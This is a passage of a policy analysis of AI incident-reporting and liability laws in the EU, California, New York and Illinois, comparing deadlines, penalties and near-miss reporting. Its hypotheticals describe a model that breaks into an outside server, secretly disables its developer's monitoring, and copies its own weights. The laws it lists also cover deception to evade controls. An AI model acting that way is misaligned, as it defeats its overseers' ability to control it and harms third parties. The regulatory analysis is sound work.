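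Protection from lawsuits has a similar drawback. Careless developers expect more lawsuits, so they would gain more from the protection, just as the dirtier chemical companies had more to gain from joining Responsible Care. The protection would also deny money to the people insurance is supposed to help, because victims can't claim on the developer's policy if they can't sue.

California's Senate Bill 813, in its 2025 form, would have rewarded safety certification rather than insurance. Developers whose AI models were certified by state-approved private bodies would have received some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The effect of such a law depends heavily on its wording. Full immunity would end a victim's case, whereas a presumption that the developer took reasonable care would let the victim win by proving that it hadn't. A presumption is safer for the public but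 protects developers less, so fewer of them might seek certification.

Trout accepts that private oversight of this kind could discourage governments from building their own expertise, though he thinks the two can work together. For example, a state could withdraw a developer's legal protection if an insurer or certifier found serious faults that the developer refused to fix. The state would need staff who know enough about AI to judge whether the faults were serious.

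A legislature could also make insurance a condition of the legal protection. A certified developer would have to hold, say, $2 billion of cover, and would lose the protection if the policy lapsed. This would probably suit a company like Anthropic, which has a lot to lose in court and could easily afford the premium. Cohere would be more likely to go without both the insurance and the protection, so a state that wanted insurance to cover potential victims would have to require it and perhaps help pay for it.

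## Which incidents must be reported by law, and what is left to choice

The European Union and California require frontier developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, and New York and Illinois will too from 1 January 2027. These laws mostly cover incidents that have done serious harm, so a developer that discovers a near miss can usually choose not to disclose it. Developers can also choose whether to join the Frontier Model Forum's agreement or sign an accord at the White House.

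### Four reporting laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), distinguish this duty from the one for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

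The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The exact deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice. Developers can show that they comply with the act by following the code or by other methods, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on a website about the act. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, while xAI signed only the chapter that contains the deadlines. Meta still has to report serious incidents, but it has more room to argue about how quickly it must do so.

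New York and Illinois largely copied the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). All three states require reports of the same four "critical safety incidents":

- Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
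- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Only the deception category clearly covers incidents in which nobody is harmed.

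| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed for training above 10^25 calculations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | As in California | As in California |
| What triggers a report | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Four critical safety incidents | As in California | As in California |
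| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | No separate deadline in the code | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | As in California | As in California |
| Usual recipient | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
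| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public-records requests | As in California | As in California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Date of effect | 2 August 2025 for new models; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

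New York's deadline was a compromise with Governor Kathy Hochul, who had proposed adopting California's 15 days and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" test. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer can't wait for its investigation to finish before reporting if it already has good reason to think an incident has occurred.

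Lawyers disagree about when the Illinois reporting duty starts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to date all the main requirements from January 2028. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets the 2028 date for safety frameworks and audits, and gives no separate date for incident reports. Developers would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

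The EU also asks for much more detail. A Californian report needs little more than the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's own use of the model. A report under the code, as reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, should describe the chain of events, the harm and the developer's response. The developer should then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Other developers could learn far more from the European report if they were able to see it.

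Penalties differ even more. Anthropic earned $1 million roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the earlier example of five firms, a firm saved $3 million by hiding a fault, so a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if the fault were certain to be exposed. The maximum European fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, which would outweigh the $3 million saving if the chance of paying it were above 1 in 500. European regulators seldom impose the maximum, but they have far more room to deter a large company than California's attorney general does.

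The state penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller company that trains a large enough model must report its incidents, but California and New York set no fine if it doesn't. An earlier text of the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, had the same gap.

### A break-in that does no damage

Suppose a developer is testing how well a new model can hack, and someone has mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The model breaks into an outside company's server, but an engineer stops it before it does any damage. The model has not tried to deceive its developer.

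None of the three state laws would clearly require a report. Nobody has tampered with the model's weights, and the deception category doesn't apply. A cyberattack without human oversight can be part of a catastrophic risk, but this break-in did no harm. The developer could therefore report the incident, tell only its rivals, or tell nobody.

European law is less clear. The code gives developers five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", including a cyberattack, and covers incidents throughout a model's life. The model did carry out an attack, but it is debatable whether a harmless attack counts as serious. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks, and the act prevails where the two differ. It is also debatable how far the act applies to a model that the developer hasn't yet put on the European market. A cautious signatory would report the break-in,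 but Meta could make a reasonable case for not reporting it.

A break-in that isn't serious counts as a near miss under the code. Developers are asked for data on a near miss only as part of a report on a serious incident to which it may be connected.

Small changes to the facts can change the answer.

| What else happens | Three American states | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No report | Five days, if the breach is serious |
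| The model secretly switches off its developer's monitoring | Report, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe | Five days, if the breach is serious |
| The model copies its own weights to the company's server, without deceiving its developer | No report unless someone is hurt | Five days |
| The company is a hospital, and a patient dies because of the attack | Report | Five days, or two if the attack also seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |

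The state laws seem too narrow in the third case. A model that copied itself onto a stranger's computer would alarm most safety researchers, and other developers would want to know how it got out. The legislatures probably wanted to avoid too many trivial reports, but they could have made incidents like this reportable without including every software bug.

Large developers might have to mention such an incident in other reports. California requires them to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, and New York and Illinois have similar rules. But developers write these assessments themselves, and they might describe a stopped break-in only vaguely or leave it out.

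### If Congress passes its own law

Two federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, had not become law by early December 2026. Each proposal's preemption clause determines whether it would override the state laws, and Congress can rewrite that clause at any point before the final vote. California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Without preemption, developers might still be able to file one report instead of four, because each state law has a procedure for accepting a federal standard about as strict as its own. If a federal law set a deadline of ten days, California could accept it, but New York and Illinois probably couldn't, because their deadline is 72 hours. New York would also require copies of the federal reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also required independent audits.

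If a federal law preempted the state laws, its content would matter more than the reduction in the number of forms. The government would learn more from a single law that covered the harmless break-in than from three state laws that leave it out. If the federal law covered only deaths, developers would no longer have to report deception, and the government would learn less than it does from the state laws.

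### The case for combining two kinds of report

A duty to report works best for harm that outsiders can see, such as an AI agent shutting down a power station. The duty is hard to enforce for problems that only the developer can find, and it gives the developer a reason not to look for them.

The reports also have different uses. Officials need to hear about serious harm quickly, because they may have to warn the public or help the victims. Reports of near misses mainly help other developers, who can usually learn the lesson without knowing which company was involved. The public also loses less from leniency towards a company when nobody has been hurt.

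These points together support a system in which the law requires reports of serious harm and protects voluntary reports of near misses. American aviation works roughly this way. Airlines must tell federal investigators about accidents, while pilots' reports to NASA are voluntary and mostly don't lead to punishment.

The four AI laws require developers to report some incidents but give very little protection to those who report. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public-records law. A near miss isn't a critical safety incident, so a developer that voluntarily reported one might get less confidentiality than a developer reporting a death, unless another exemption applied. Neither California nor New York keeps reports out of court or promises leniency to companies that come forward.

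The EU offers a little more reassurance. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm is unsure whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does, a patient's family or a hacked company could use the facts in a report to build a case.

Employees have somewhat better protection. California's rules cover staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on any investigation. These rules are more useful to an engineer who thinks a disaster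 is coming than to one who only wants other companies to check whether their test environments are connected to the internet.

### Whether a legal duty makes firms say less

Companies have a reason to read a legal definition narrowly. Suppose a developer's lawyers think that an incident has an even chance of counting as critical, and that outsiders have a 1 in 10 chance of finding out about it. If reporting costs $4 million and the fine is $1 million, staying silent costs an average of $50,000 in fines. The fine alone wouldn't give the company enough reason to report, but the risk of being caught in a cover-up might, since that could cost it far more than $1 million.

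The "reasonable belief" test in New York and Illinois makes it harder to avoid a report by leaving an investigation unfinished. But it doesn't clarify vague phrases such as "materially increased", which the developer interprets first. Regulators could help by publishing examples, including the harmless break-in. New York's new office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could settle some of these cases without waiting for the legislature.

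A duty to report could also make companies more guarded with one another. Suppose a developer tells the Forum on Monday that a model appeared to tamper with its monitoring. By Friday its engineers are sure that the model did so deceptively, and the company reports this to New York. The attorney general might cite the message to the Forum as evidence that the 72 hours began on Monday. A lawyer who foresaw this would want to hold the message back. The law reduces the problem by letting developers amend a report later, so the company could file a brief one on Monday and correct it on Friday.

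California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, the document that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risks. If a company promised in its framework to share reports of near misses with its rivals, the state could enforce that promise. That would make the promise more believable than anything in the voluntary agreements, but it might also lead a cautious company to leave the promise out.

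England's health service offers some evidence that mandatory and voluntary reporting can coexist. Since 2010 its hospitals have had to report incidents that cause severe harm or death, while reporting of lesser incidents has remained largely voluntary. Total reports rose from a little over one million a year around 2010 to about two million by 2018/19, and less than 1% involved severe harm or death. The duty evidently didn't stop staff from reporting lesser incidents. But hospital staff made most of these reports, and company lawyers may be more easily discouraged from reporting than nurses are.

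### The disadvantage of going first

A developer may stay silent about an incident because it fears that customers will move to a rival with the same problem. Suppose two developers each have a serious incident. If only one admits it, it loses $10 million of business to the other, but if both do, customers have no reason to switch. An enforced duty to report would remove this fear, because each developer could report without giving the other an advantage.

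Requiring every developer to report wouldn't help one that had the only serious incident that year. Confidentiality would help it more, since customers can't react to a report they never see. But if a yearly summary mentioned a single incident, people in the industry might still guess whose it was. State penalties are also so low that a company can't be sure its rivals are reporting too.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have wanted competitors to face the same rules. The incident-reporting requirements added little work for either company, because both already had to report the same four kinds of incident in California. The bill's yearly independent audit was more of a burden, so their support for a bill that included it is better evidence that they were willing to accept new obligations.

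The state laws do little to help developers learn from one another. If a company reported an incident to California in January 2027, other developers might first read about it in the state's January 2028 summary, with the details removed. They would still need something like the Forum's agreement to get a useful warning in time.

### What happened when other sectors made reporting compulsory

Since February 2018, Australia has required organisations to report serious data breaches. Its privacy regulator received 114 voluntary reports in the year to June 2017 and 964 reports of qualifying breaches in the year from April 2018. The UK made a similar change in May 2018 under the EU's data-protection law. Most organisations there had previously reported by choice, and reports rose from about 3,300 a year to about 14,000.

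These figures suggest that voluntary reporting had missed most breaches, though publicity about the new laws and a real increase in breaches may explain part of the rise. They don't support the fear that mandatory reporting makes companies define incidents as narrowly as possible. The UK regulator had a problem with over-reporting instead. Fewer than 1 in 5 of the cases it closed in the first year needed any action from the organisation, and fewer than 1 in 200 led to a fine or a formal improvement plan.

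Data-protection fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue, which gave organisations good reason to report incidents when in doubt. The EU's AI fines are similar in scale and might have a similar effect. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so developers have much less reason to report a doubtful incident there.

In 2001, Denmark made it compulsory to report aviation incidents even when nobody was hurt. Failing to report became an offence, but anyone who reported within 72 hours was generally safe from punishment, and officials had to keep the report confidential. The protection didn't cover accidents or sabotage. Danish air traffic control had been receiving about 15 reports a year, and received more than 900 in the first year under the new law.

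The effects of compulsion and protection can't be separated in the Danish figures, because both began together. The figures do weaken the argument that near-miss reports have to be voluntary. Since 2004, Pennsylvania's hospitals have had to report events that could have harmed a patient as well as those that did. They submit more than 200,000 reports a year, about 97% of them on events that did no harm.

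A protected duty to report near misses might therefore work for AI, but it would be harder to enforce. Radar can show that two aircraft came too close, whereas a developer controls most records of what its agents did. Independent audits would make states less dependent on what developers choose to report. The Illinois audits, which start in 2028, will check whether developers follow their safety frameworks, including their procedures for identifying and responding to incidents. An auditor who reads the logs may find unreported near misses, and a state could then ask the developer why it did not report them.

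California's emergency office must produce its first anonymised summary from 1 January 2027. If the summary lists no incidents, developers may have hidden some, or none may have met the law's definition. Even the break-ins of July 2026 may not have met that definition.
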